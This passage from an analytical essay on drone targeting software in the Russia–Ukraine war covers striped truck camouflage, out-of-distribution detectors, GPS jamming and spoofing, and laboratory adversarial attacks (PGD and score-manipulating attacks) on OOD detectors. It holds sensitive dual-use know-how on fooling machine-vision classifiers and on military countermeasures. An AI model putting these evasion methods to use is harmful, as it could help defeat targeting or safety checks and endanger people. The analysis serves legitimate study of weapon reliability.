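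Soldiers can often choose when to walk. If an army learns that its cloaks work best just before dawn, it can move its infantry then, and a natural condition that makes up a small part of a benchmark becomes the usual one the detector faces. Keeping still can also help against ordinary cameras. In Venkat and Anjali's colour footage, a motionless person in earth tones was among the object detectors' 16 best candidates in at most 7.5% of cases, though they filmed only one person at one site.

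A tester who tests weather and covers separately can miss the worst combinations. With five covers and six weather conditions, testing every cover in mild weather and every condition without a cover takes 11 tests. Testing every cover in every condition takes 30, and only this full set would include the cheap blanket on warm ground.

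## Striped Russian trucks: real targets that look unfamiliar

Photographs from late May 2026 show Russian supply trucks in bold black and white stripes. The stripes make the trucks easier for a person to spot, but were apparently meant to confuse the software in Ukrainian attack drones.

### Drones on the supply roads

Ukraine had spent the spring attacking trucks and fuel tankers up to 200 km behind the front, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Such mid-range strikes rose fourfold between February and May, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May.

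The Hornet, one of the main drones in this campaign, is made by the US company Perennial Autonomy and reportedly costs $6,000. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, pieced together how it works from media reports and Russian studies of wreckage. It usually flies along a road at up to 200 metres above the ground. Its software shows the operator the types of object it has detected, and the operator picks one. The drone can then lock on from about 300 to 500 metres away and dive without further help.

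Accounts differ on how much control the software has. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said that the drones can recognise and attack a target without the operator, but that his unit's policy is for a person to make the decision. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) that a Hornet can select a Russian truck even without a connection to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI is unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment.

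The photographs show at least two patterns. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes broad zebra stripes on a KAMAZ truck and swirling, leaf-like shapes on a Ural, with paint even on the wheels and tyres. RFE/RL suggests the swirls came later and may show the pattern evolving, but both appeared within days of each other, so Russian units may have been trying two designs at once. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too", but would not give details.

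The press called the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's distance and heading. The trucks' paint serves a different purpose, because a drone that can steer all the way to its target has to recognise the truck but doesn't have to predict its course.

### Whether the paint worked

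No public evidence shows whether the paint saved any trucks. Many early opinions were sceptical, including Russian ones. iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“* quotes the Russian military channel Dva Mayora, which joked that the stripes would help only if the trucks drove in a herd of zebras. The Azov officer, who had an obvious reason to sound confident, told TWZ that Russia had no effective way to protect its supplies yet. He mentioned nets and men with shotguns but not paint.

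By October, Russia was apparently doing better against the Hornet. In UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet*, a Ukrainian lieutenant with the call sign Alex says that Russian forces have to some extent learned to counter it, but he doesn't say how. Sputnik Brasil's *Confunde caminhões com ônibus* (2026), from Russian state media, credits jamming, radar and small arms. Neither article mentions paint. Hornets were still hitting trucks on the R-280 highway that month, according to footage described in UA.News' *Ukrainian Hornet drones attack Russian trucks on the route to Crimea*.

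As with the thermal cloaks, strike videos can't settle the question, because they leave out the trucks that escaped. A useful study would count every truck the drones filmed on one road and compare the share of striped trucks attacked with the share of green ones. Ukrainian units may have the recordings for such a comparison, but they have not published one.

### Why stripes might confuse a classifier

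RFE/RL suggests that a classifier would learn to recognize Russian trucks by cues such as dark green paint and the letter Z. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster that the stripes would affect a drone's performance if its training images don't include them.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", which makes this a case of covariate shift. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Lab, attributes the problem to "brittleness", a model's reliance on a few very specific features.

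An earlier note, Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), goes further and says experts "confirm" that zebra patterns can throw off optical systems. That claim is based on the same comments from Humphreys, not on a test. His explanation is plausible and fits benchmark results on changed appearance, but it isn't evidence of how the Hornet's model reacts to these trucks.

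As with any oddly painted target, the software might miss a striped truck, mislabel it, or label it correctly while an OOD detector flags it. The truck may escape in all three cases, but only in the third would it escape because of the OOD detector. No public source says whether the Hornet has such a detector. A rule to ignore objects below a certain confidence would have a similar effect.

### Tyres on bombers

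Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored ones.

In a September 2024 discussion of AI, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models struggle to identify a plane with tyres on it. TWZ treats this as confirmation of its theory. Her remark is good evidence that a well-placed official thought such a simple change could defeat a model, but it included no test results, and she did not say that any missile had missed because of tyres.

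Trucks may gain more from this kind of disguise than bombers do. A parked bomber stays at a known spot on an airfield, so a missile could still hit it using coordinates. A truck moves, so a person or a machine has to find it on the road. An airbase also contains few civilian objects that look like bombers, whereas a road is full of vehicles that look like army trucks.

### A correct flag that saves the enemy's truck

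An OOD detector fails against a good replica by not flagging it. It may flag a striped truck, as its developers validated it to do, because the truck looks unlike the training data. If the flag triggers a halt, the weapon stops its attack on a real military target, which is what the enemy wanted when it painted the truck.

Auto24, a Ukrainian motoring site, described much the same outcome without mentioning OOD detectors. It wrote that if the system can't identify a truck as a military target with enough confidence, the attack may be delayed or need extra confirmation from the operator.

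The table shows an invented example. A weapon with an OOD detector and no link to an operator searches a road used by 100 striped army trucks and 400 civilian vehicles.

| What the software does | Striped army trucks | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no object or gives a harmless label | 40 | 380 |
| Labels it "army truck" and flags it | 45 | 12 |
| Labels it "army truck" without a flag | 15 | 8 |

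If the weapon attacks everything in the last row and nothing else, it hits 15 army trucks and 8 civilian vehicles. Without the detector, it would have hit 60 army trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. The detector saves 12 civilian vehicles, as its designers intended, but it also saves 45 enemy trucks.

Under a benchmark that counts changed appearance as out-of-distribution, those 45 flags are successes, and the detector caught 75% of the striped trucks that reached it. Yang and colleagues also tried a rule under which a detector should flag only what the classifier gets wrong. Under that rule, the same 45 flags are mistakes, because the classifier had labelled these trucks correctly. An army that buys a detector based on its benchmark score should find out which rule the testers used.

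The result is much better if the link works. The weapon refers the 57 flagged vehicles to an operator, who can probably recognise most of the 45 striped trucks and call off the attacks on the 12 civilian vehicles. But the operator may not have much time, because a Hornet cruising at 100 to 120 km/h covers its usual lock-on distance of 300 to 500 metres in about 9 to 18 seconds. If the operator takes longer, the drone has to turn back and find the truck again, which uses battery. Without a link, nobody can overrule the halt, so jamming makes the paint more effective.

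Adjusting the threshold may not help. Suppose an ordinary army truck gets a familiarity score of 0.8, a green civilian truck 0.5 and a striped army truck 0.3. Any threshold low enough to let the weapon attack the striped truck also lets it attack the green civilian one. These scores are invented, but the order is realistic, because detectors in the ImageNet-OOD tests often rated new kinds of object as more familiar than known objects that looked very different from usual.

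### Civilian vehicles on the same roads

An army that misses 45 targets because of its out-of-distribution detector will be tempted to switch the detector off. In the example, it would then attack 12 more civilian vehicles. The army could also decide that anything truck-shaped and unfamiliar is probably Russian and attack it. It would then hit striped trucks, but also fire engines, vans covered in advertising and any truck from a country missing from the training images.

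The risk is real because Ukraine has been hitting trucks on roads that, RFE/RL notes, civilian and military vehicles share. In Fakti.bg's *Drone attacks car in DPR*, Denis Pushilin, the Moscow-appointed head of the occupied Donetsk region, claims that drones hit a moving car in July, killing its driver, and a passenger bus, injuring at least nine people. Pushilin represents one side in the war, and the article doesn't identify the type of drone or say whether software chose the targets, so the incidents can't show that a classifier made a mistake.

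The same caution applies to Russian claims about the Hornet's software. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin says that the drone flies to a road, turns to follow it and looks for the types of object in its database. Sputnik Brasil reports that he said it can make mistakes with similar objects, and ran the story under a headline claiming that the drone confuses trucks with buses. He may well be right, since any classifier has difficulty telling similar objects apart, but the article gives no example or error rate, and Russian state media have good reason to portray the weapon as indiscriminate.

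De Cubber warned of the opposite mistake, which is letting a model generalise too far. He told RFE/RL that engineers who train a model on military buses wouldn't want it to extend the label to school buses. Recognising a truck in any paint requires this sort of generalisation. KAMAZ also makes civilian trucks, and paint is one of the main differences between those and the army's. A model that learns to ignore paint would be better at finding striped army trucks, but it would have less information to distinguish them from civilian ones.

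### Operators who see through the paint

The most common objection to the stripes is that they don't fool people. Humphreys agrees that a human can easily see through the disguise, and TWZ points out that the painted trucks are far more conspicuous than ordinary ones. The paint could even be counterproductive if an operator watches the video and makes every decision.

But the operator may rely on the software to find the truck in the first place. Let p be the chance that the software points out a truck, and h the chance that the operator notices it unaided. If the two are independent, the chance that somebody or something finds the truck is

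p + (1 − p)h.

Suppose the paint cuts p from 90% to 30%. If an operator watching a single drone closely notices 90% of trucks unaided, the total falls only from 99% to 93%. If the operator is watching several drones and notices only 30% unaided, the total falls from 93% to 51%. Bright stripes would presumably raise h as well. If they raised it to 60% for the busy operator, the total would be 72%, still well below the 93% for an unpainted truck.

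The percentages are invented, but an operator could plausibly be that busy. The Azov officer said that autonomy allows his unit to launch several drones at once, and RFE/RL reports that one person could oversee several Hornets. An operator can recognize a truck despite its paint only while watching the right screen, and armies are adopting this software partly to reduce the number of people needed to watch.

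The paint probably does little once the operator has chosen a target. The Russian channel Voyenny Osvedomitel, quoted by iDNES.cz, doubted that stripes would confuse a correlation tracker, software that follows a patch of the image from one frame to the next. Such a tracker doesn't need to identify the patch as a truck, and strong contrast may make the patch easier to follow. TWZ also assumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection during the search, not to disrupt the final dive.

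### Thermal cameras

The stripes may also be ineffective against thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, argues in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that mainly detects heat. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, wrote that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes.

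This objection to the paint is strong in general but weaker for the Hornet. Shumlianskyi lists two daytime cameras on the drone and mentions a thermal camera only in Russian reports of experiments from early spring 2026. A Hornet without a thermal camera would depend on the kind of image that the paint changes. It would also be less useful at night, although Shumlianskyi notes reports of attacks at dusk, which may mean that some Hornets have low-light cameras.

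The paint could also affect how the truck looks in a thermal image. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in the same Modern Ghana article that it matters whether the paint itself reduces the truck's thermal signature or comes with separate thermal camouflage. Black paint usually absorbs more sunlight than white, so faint stripes might show up in a thermal image on a sunny day. The stripes would hardly hide a hot engine, but a detector might flag them too.

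### Retraining, repainting and hunting for stripes

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, Russia would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also told France 24 (in an article republished by Modern Ghana) that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the trucks.

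Developers might not have to wait for thousands of sightings. TWZ notes that they can train such models quickly in a digital environment, so they could add stripes, swirls and many random patterns to existing pictures of trucks, in the hope that the model learns to rely on the shape of the cab and the wheels. If it did, Russia would gain little from repainting its trucks. TWZ considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and credits Moore with the point that programmers could spend a lot of time on the problem and have little to show for it when the next pattern appeared.

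Ukraine has one advantage in that it can copy a retrained model to every drone that can run it, while Russian crews have to repaint each truck by hand. But if only a few hundred trucks use a vital road, repainting them could still be quicker than collecting images, training a model and checking that it hasn't become worse at anything else.

An OOD detector would need its own update. If the classifier still recognises striped trucks and only the detector flags them, there may be a quicker fix than retraining. A nearest-neighbour detector would stop flagging the trucks if enough images that closely match them were added to its stored set. It would also stop flagging anything else whose features lie close to those images, including a civilian lorry in a similar pattern.

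TWZ suggests that Ukraine could also teach drones to hunt for the painted patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An older study from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, partly supports the idea. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a model to detect ten patches that other researchers had designed to hide objects from detection software. He pasted the patches digitally, at random sizes and positions, onto 1,667 satellite image tiles from the RarePlanes collection, and kept a fifth of the tiles for validation.

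On 1,029 separate test images, the model reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported patches that are real, with recall R, the share of real patches that the model reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall are both 99.9%, F1 is 0.999. Van Etten concluded that a patch this easy to find is hardly camouflage, even if it stops software from recognising the aircraft underneath.

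The result is impressive, but the model had trained on the same ten patches it then had to find. The result therefore supports using the model to find a pattern Ukraine already knows, but gives little evidence that it would find a new one. The patches were also clean digital images, and mud, shadow and distance would make real stripes harder to detect.

False alarms are a bigger concern on a road, where striped trucks are rare. Suppose a drone's software finds 95% of striped trucks and wrongly reports stripes on one in every thousand other objects. It would report 19 of 20 striped trucks, but also 10 of 10,000 other vehicles, signs and buildings, so about a third of its reports would be wrong. Marijan warned France 24 that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

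An OOD detector might miss these errors, because the retraining that made stripes familiar could also make the look-alikes familiar. If Ukrainian drones treated stripes as proof of a military vehicle, Russia could also make cheap decoys by painting stripes on wrecked lorries.

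## Jamming and spoofing: how fast countermeasures replace one another

Jamming and spoofing interfere with the signals that a weapon uses to find its position or stay in contact with its operator, whereas paint changes what a drone's camera records. Jamming blocks a signal, while spoofing supplies a plausible false one. The dates are better documented than for decoys or paint, so these cases give a better idea of how long a new measure keeps working.

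### A missing signal and a false one

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For satellite i at a known position pᵢ, the measured distance is

dᵢ = |x − pᵢ| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, b is the error of its clock and c is the speed of light. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

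Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) explains in Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024) that a jammer floods the receiver with noise until it loses the satellite signal. With fewer than four usable signals, the receiver cannot calculate a unique position. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes a defence in which the receiver rejects all signals from the jammer's direction and uses satellites elsewhere in the sky. Several jammers in different directions could defeat this defence.

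Spoofing can use false time stamps, as Kyiv Post describes. The receiver still has enough equations to calculate a position, but the result is wrong. An error of a ten-millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 30 metres. Unlike a jammed receiver, which can indicate that it has no position, a spoofed receiver gives a false one. If the false signals agree with each other, nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

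### Shells, bombs and rockets

The best-known case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10% within several months, according to a confidential Ukrainian assessment obtained by The Washington Post. Kyiv Post, summarising New York Times reporting, puts the hit rate at 55% in January and 6% in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts. At those rates, a crew needed about two shells per hit in January and 17 in August.

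In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), Patt told a US congressional committee that the collapse was much faster, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. He credits the figures to the RUSI researcher Jack Watling but doesn't explain how they were measured. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, gives the same percentages and cites an interview. Both accounts may come from the same source.

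The Ukrainian assessment is better evidence because it rests on direct observation of where shells landed. Its later figures are less reliable because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and many impacts went unobserved. Both timelines could be right if accuracy collapsed within weeks wherever Russia brought in jammers, while the average across three fronts fell more slowly.

Jamming may not explain the whole decline. The Post reports that guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't rely on GPS, also became less effective, and that the reason is unclear.

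JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one, is a clearer example of each side responding to the other. Ukraine introduced it in February 2023, to Russia's surprise. Within weeks, jamming had cut the success rate, and bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July.

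The rate was still above 60% for much of the year. RUSI notes that jamming made JDAMs less accurate but didn't stop them from working. How much that matters depends on the target. Jamming can make HIMARS rockets miss by 15 metres or more, which may be tolerable against a large depot but puts a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge in the water.

Another bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time, but Russia had had only about five months to respond to it. Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023 and finished the assessments by April 2024. A ground-launched version did so badly that Ukraine stopped using it, according to The Japan Times (2024). A Pentagon official said that a weapon, which experts took to be this version, had failed because of jamming as well as tactical and logistical problems.

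### From radio to glass fibre

Kostiuk and colleagues describe a similar series of countermeasures involving small drones. In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns from 8 to 10 km away. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas.

First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a live video feed, arrived in early 2023. Over that year, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg. Soldiers also listened for the frequencies enemy drones were using and jammed them. Units that could change frequency quickly survived longer. Patt, again crediting Watling, said a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before Russian jamming forced its users to reprogram or replace it.

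Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so they have no radio link to jam or spoof. Ukraine experimented with them in 2022 but struggled to make many, and Russia was the first to use them on a large scale. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) dates their impact to mid-2024, while Kostiuk and colleagues date the increase in Russian production to November 2024.

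The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and most Russian models fly only 10 to 25 km. But jammers don't work against these drones, so defenders have had to rely on physical measures such as guns, barriers and interceptor drones. Wire guidance is decades old, as Stepanenko points out, but it got around the jammers while both armies were still working on more sophisticated software.

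The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Russia also began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to Molniya drones in late 2025. Molniyas are cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam, and they normally reach about 30 km. In January 2026, Russia used drones with Starlink to attack vehicles up to 100 km behind the front. These drones flew low and resisted Ukrainian jamming.

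Ukraine responded by asking SpaceX, which runs Starlink, to cut Russia off. The company did so on 1 February, 17 days after the first reported use of Starlink on the BM-35, the type of drone that struck the replica F-16 at Kanatove. A Ukrainian brigade commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute. In the meantime, Russia could fall back on mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to each other, but these need many drones in the air at once.

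### Machine vision for the last stretch

A drone can also cope with a broken link by finishing the attack alone, as the Hornet does once the operator has picked a target. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish basic systems, which follow a patch of contrast and need no training, from advanced ones, which have a target classifier that uses machine learning to tell types of object apart.

In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years described the technology as "raw", according to Stepanenko. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres away. Another manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line instead of next to likely targets. Software that guides a drone over the last 500 metres is of little use if the drone loses contact with its pilot soon after launch.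 The Hornet can follow a road by itself before locking on, which suggests that the technology had improved a good deal by 2026.

The software can also fail without enemy interference. Footage published in late January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Stepanenko mentions no decoy, jamming or camouflage that could have caused this. The tracker may have switched from the vehicle to a nearby patch with similar contrast, or a classifier may have mistaken the debris for a vehicle.

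It isn't certain how much the software did. Lancet videos from that period often showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". The journalist David Hambling, quoted by Breaking Defense, noted that viewers can't tell from video alone whether the software was steering the drone or just highlighting the target for its operator. He also noticed that the box and message had disappeared from later videos, and concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it.

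That guess is reasonable but unconfirmed. Freedberg (2024) quotes Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, who called the claims about the Lancet-3's autonomy unverified, and the analyst Sam Bendett, who said the technology needed much more testing.

The Lancet case shows why testers need to know how often a system fails when the enemy does nothing. Suppose a drone loses track of 10% of ordinary trucks and 25% of striped ones under the same conditions. The stripes account for only 15 of those 25 percentage points, so blaming them for every loss would overstate their effect.

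An OOD detector might not have caught the Lancet's error either. If it had scored the target only at lock-on, its input would have been an armoured vehicle, which was presumably familiar. To catch the switch to the debris, it would have had to keep scoring the target until impact, and the Lancet had little time left to turn away that late in its flight.

### An ordinary image of the wrong place

An image-based OOD detector scores only the picture, not the drone's position. Suppose an army sends a drone to attack trucks on a military road, and spoofing diverts it to a civilian road 3 km away. The camera records an ordinary truck on an ordinary road. The classifier labels the truck correctly and the image contains nothing unusual for the detector to flag, but attacking the truck would be a serious mistake. Restricting the drone's attacks to a certain area wouldn't help if the software enforces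 the limit using the false position.

| Interference | Image on board | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed satellite navigation | Normal | The receiver has no position |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | Normal, but possibly of the wrong place | Another navigation system disagrees |
| Jammed control link | Normal | Commands stop arriving |
| Jammed video link | Normal | The operator's picture breaks up or disappears |

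Jamming can corrupt a classifier's input if the classifier runs on a computer on the ground and receives the transmitted video. A detector might then flag the corrupted video, since Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged every image of pure noise. A detector that scores the whole scene might also react if a drone trained on farmland strayed over a city, but it would miss a move from one field to the next.

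Comparing independent sources of position is more promising. Ukrainian officials told the Post that the British Storm Shadow missile is less susceptible to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the terrain below with a stored map. Software on a drone could raise an alarm whenever

|satellite position − position from another system| > limit.

If the other system can be wrong by 50 metres, the limit has to be at least 50 metres to avoid false alarms. The check would catch a false position 500 metres from the true one but could miss one 40 metres off, an error large enough to hit the house next to a depot.

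Another advantage of a cable is that a person watching clear video may notice that a road is the wrong one without any of these checks. But people can also struggle to tell roads apart in unfamiliar countryside.

### Estimates of the cycle

The published estimates of the countermeasure cycle range from two weeks to about seven months.

| What the estimate covers | Time | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
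| Peak efficiency of a new weapon | About 2 weeks | Patt | Credited to Watling, method not given |
| Life of a radio before reprogramming or replacement | About 3 months | Patt | Credited to Watling, method not given |
| Excalibur's fall from 55% to 6% | About 7 months | Kyiv Post | Ukrainian data on nearly 3,000 shells |
| JDAM's fall after its introduction | Weeks | The Washington Post | Ukrainian assessments |
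| JDAM's fall after the May upgrade | About 2 months | The Washington Post | Ukrainian assessments |
| Russian substitute for Starlink | About 6 months | Institute for the Study of War | Forecast by a Ukrainian commander |

These figures measure different things. JDAM passed its peak after two weeks but remained useful for months. Excalibur's seven months cover its fall from a high hit rate to near-total failure, so Russia must have had a partly effective countermeasure well before the end. The Starlink forecast comes closest to the definition of a countermeasure cycle, but it was a prediction about one difficult technology.

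Kostiuk and colleagues warn that lessons about drones, AI and electronic warfare can become outdated "within weeks". They drew on interviews with soldiers and developers but give no calculation to support that timescale. In 2024, Ukrainian officials told the Post that they expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

None of these figures measures how long a target classifier stays reliable against new paint or decoys. Those countermeasures could change more slowly than jamming, since repainting trucks takes more work than reprogramming a jammer.

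### Outdated for three weeks in eight

Suppose the enemy introduces a new measure every eight weeks, and the defender needs three weeks to collect data, retrain the classifier and test it. For those three weeks, the system runs on a validation that doesn't cover what it is facing. If C is the length of the cycle and R is the time needed for an update, the outdated share of the time is

R / C = 3 / 8 = 37.5%,

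as long as R is no longer than C. An outdated validation doesn't necessarily mean that the system fails, because the old model may cope with the new measure. But nobody has shown that it does.

Suppose the classifier finds 80% of targets when it is up to date and 20% when it isn't. Its average detection rate is then 0.8 × (1 − R/C) + 0.2 × R/C.

| Time to update | Outdated share | Average share of targets found |
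|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12.5% | 72.5% |
| 3 weeks | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| 6 weeks | 75% | 35% |
| 10 weeks | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the update against the first measure arrives in week 10, but the enemy switched to the second in week 8. Hiring a second team doesn't solve this. If that team starts on the second measure as soon as it appears, it finishes in week 18, two weeks after the third has replaced it. Each update therefore counters the previous measure and isn't a valid test of the current one, though it may still be useful if the enemy reuses old measures or if they remain in use on part of the front.

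The system becomes outdated when the measure appears, which may be well before anyone notices it. If noticing the change takes a week, the whole update takes four weeks and the system is outdated half the time. An OOD detector could help here even if its individual flags are unreliable, because a sudden rise in flags across many drones would suggest a new paint scheme.

Even 37.5% may be too optimistic, because it assumes that fighting is spread evenly over the eight weeks. An enemy who has prepared a new measure can hold it back until a major attack. If the attack lasts two weeks, the defender's system is outdated throughout.

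### Battlefield data

Ukraine can shorten the update by pooling what its units record. Stepanenko describes Delta, a cloud-based system that combines information from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units. A linked application, Vezha, streams and analyses drone video, using an AI system called Avengers to find targets. She thinks this could give Ukraine an advantage in training models. In June 2025, Russia was still developing an equivalent.

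Sharing footage shortens the update needed for a new paint scheme. Testers need about 140 labelled examples to measure a success rate of around 90% to within five percentage points. If engineers need another 140 for training, a unit that films 20 painted trucks a day takes 14 days to collect them all, but ten such units that share their footage take less than two. If training takes three days and testing four, the update drops from 21 days to nine, and the share of an eight-week cycle in which the model is out of date falls from 37.5% to 16%.

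More data can't shorten the testing, which takes almost half of the nine days. Skipping it would risk the sort of premature release that Hambling suspected with the Lancet. Kostiuk and colleagues add that engineers tune terminal guidance systems to particular airframes and that crews can't swap them in the field. A model that works on one drone may therefore need to be tested again on another.

Patt offers some evidence that fast updates help. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% efficiency, he said, while those that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%. He doesn't define efficiency. Units with their own programmers may also have better pilots or more money, so faster updates probably don't account for the whole gap.

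Retraining a target classifier can't repair every loss. When Excalibur loses its satellite signal, it needs changes to its receiver or another way to navigate, and both depend on the manufacturer. A US defence official told the Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but the official gave no examples. The improved JDAM arrived about three months after the first version.

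Large collections of combat data also have gaps. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained software that coordinates groups of drones on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. But when jamming cuts a drone's video link, its last images are lost unless someone recovers the drone, so the pooled data will overrepresent flights on which jamming failed. Fibre-optic drones should help fill this gap because they can keep sending video from areas where radio drones lose their link.

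## Laboratory attacks on the detectors, and what can be guaranteed

Combat footage shows only the countermeasures an enemy has already tried. In a laboratory, researchers can look for new ones by letting software adjust an image until a model's output is wrong. They call the result an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. What such an experiment means for a weapon depends on the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

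### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether 16 detectors from OpenOOD could detect adversarial examples. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and wanted it to give a wrong label, but didn't try to evade the detector, which should have made the attacks easier to detect.

On ImageNet photographs, the four attacks succeeded against the ResNet-50 classifier in 93% to 100% of cases. Two of them could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. One of these, PGD, refines the change over many rounds, while the other makes it in a single step. The third searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. The fourth changed only a square of 60 by 60 pixels but could change those pixels by any amount, so the square was visible.

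For AUROC, untouched photographs count as in-distribution here and attacked ones as OOD.

| Detector | PGD | Single step | Smallest change | Visible square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% | 10.64% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |
| KNN | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 48.40% |
| ASH | 0.19% | 69.99% | 60.88% | 8.49% |
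| SCALE | 0.20% | 66.28% | 57.77% | 6.90% |

SCALE, a newer relative of ASH, scored 0.20% against PGD, meaning that it rated the attacked photograph as more familiar in 998 of 1,000 pairs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the untouched photographs, it accepted nearly all the attacked ones.

A detector with such a reversed ranking responds strongly to the attack, but it scores attacked inputs as more familiar than clean ones. This is probably because PGD keeps pushing the classifier towards a wrong label until the classifier is extremely confident in that label, and MSP, energy, ASH and SCALE all score an input as more familiar when the evidence for one class is strong.

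If every attacker used PGD, a defender could reverse the rule and flag the images with the highest scores, which would give SCALE an AUROC of 99.8%. But the reversed rule would fail on ordinary unfamiliar photographs. For example, ASH's AUROC on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets would drop from 95.7% to 4.3%. Flagging both very low and very high scores would avoid this problem, but an attacker could evade that rule by aiming for a score in the middle.

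The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against two of the other attacks. It measures how far an image's features are from the class averages, and PGD probably moves them far from all of those averages. The attack that looks for the smallest change stops once the label flips, when the features have hardly moved. KNN also measures distance but reached only 56% against PGD, possibly because it scales all feature vectors to the same length.

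On natural shift, ASH scored best of the first five detectors in the table and Mahalanobis scored worst. Under PGD attack, their order was reversed. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on either natural or attacked images, but rarely on both. An army that chose its detector by its scores on natural shift could easily have chosen one that PGD defeats completely.

The choice of attack matters just as much to a tester. Someone who tried only the single-step attack would have rated the energy detector at 74%, although an attack with the same limit on each pixel took it to 0.12%. (The study also prints results for a second classifier, Swin-T, but they are identical to those for a smaller version of ImageNet, which looks like a copying error.)

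### Raising and lowering the score

An attacker who knows about the detector can target its score directly. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests two such attacks, assuming the attacker knows the classifier and the scoring rule. One raises the score of an unfamiliar image so that it passes, as a decoy maker would want. The other lowers the score of a familiar image so that the detector flags it. Painting a truck might have the same effect.

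Stoica and colleagues wanted detectors to accept an attacked photograph of a cat, because it still shows a cat. Lorenz and colleagues wanted detectors to flag attacked photographs of familiar objects. This is the same disagreement as the one about repainted trucks, and because the two studies define success differently, their AUROC figures aren't comparable.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The results are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images. The first column gives the largest change allowed in any colour value, out of 255.

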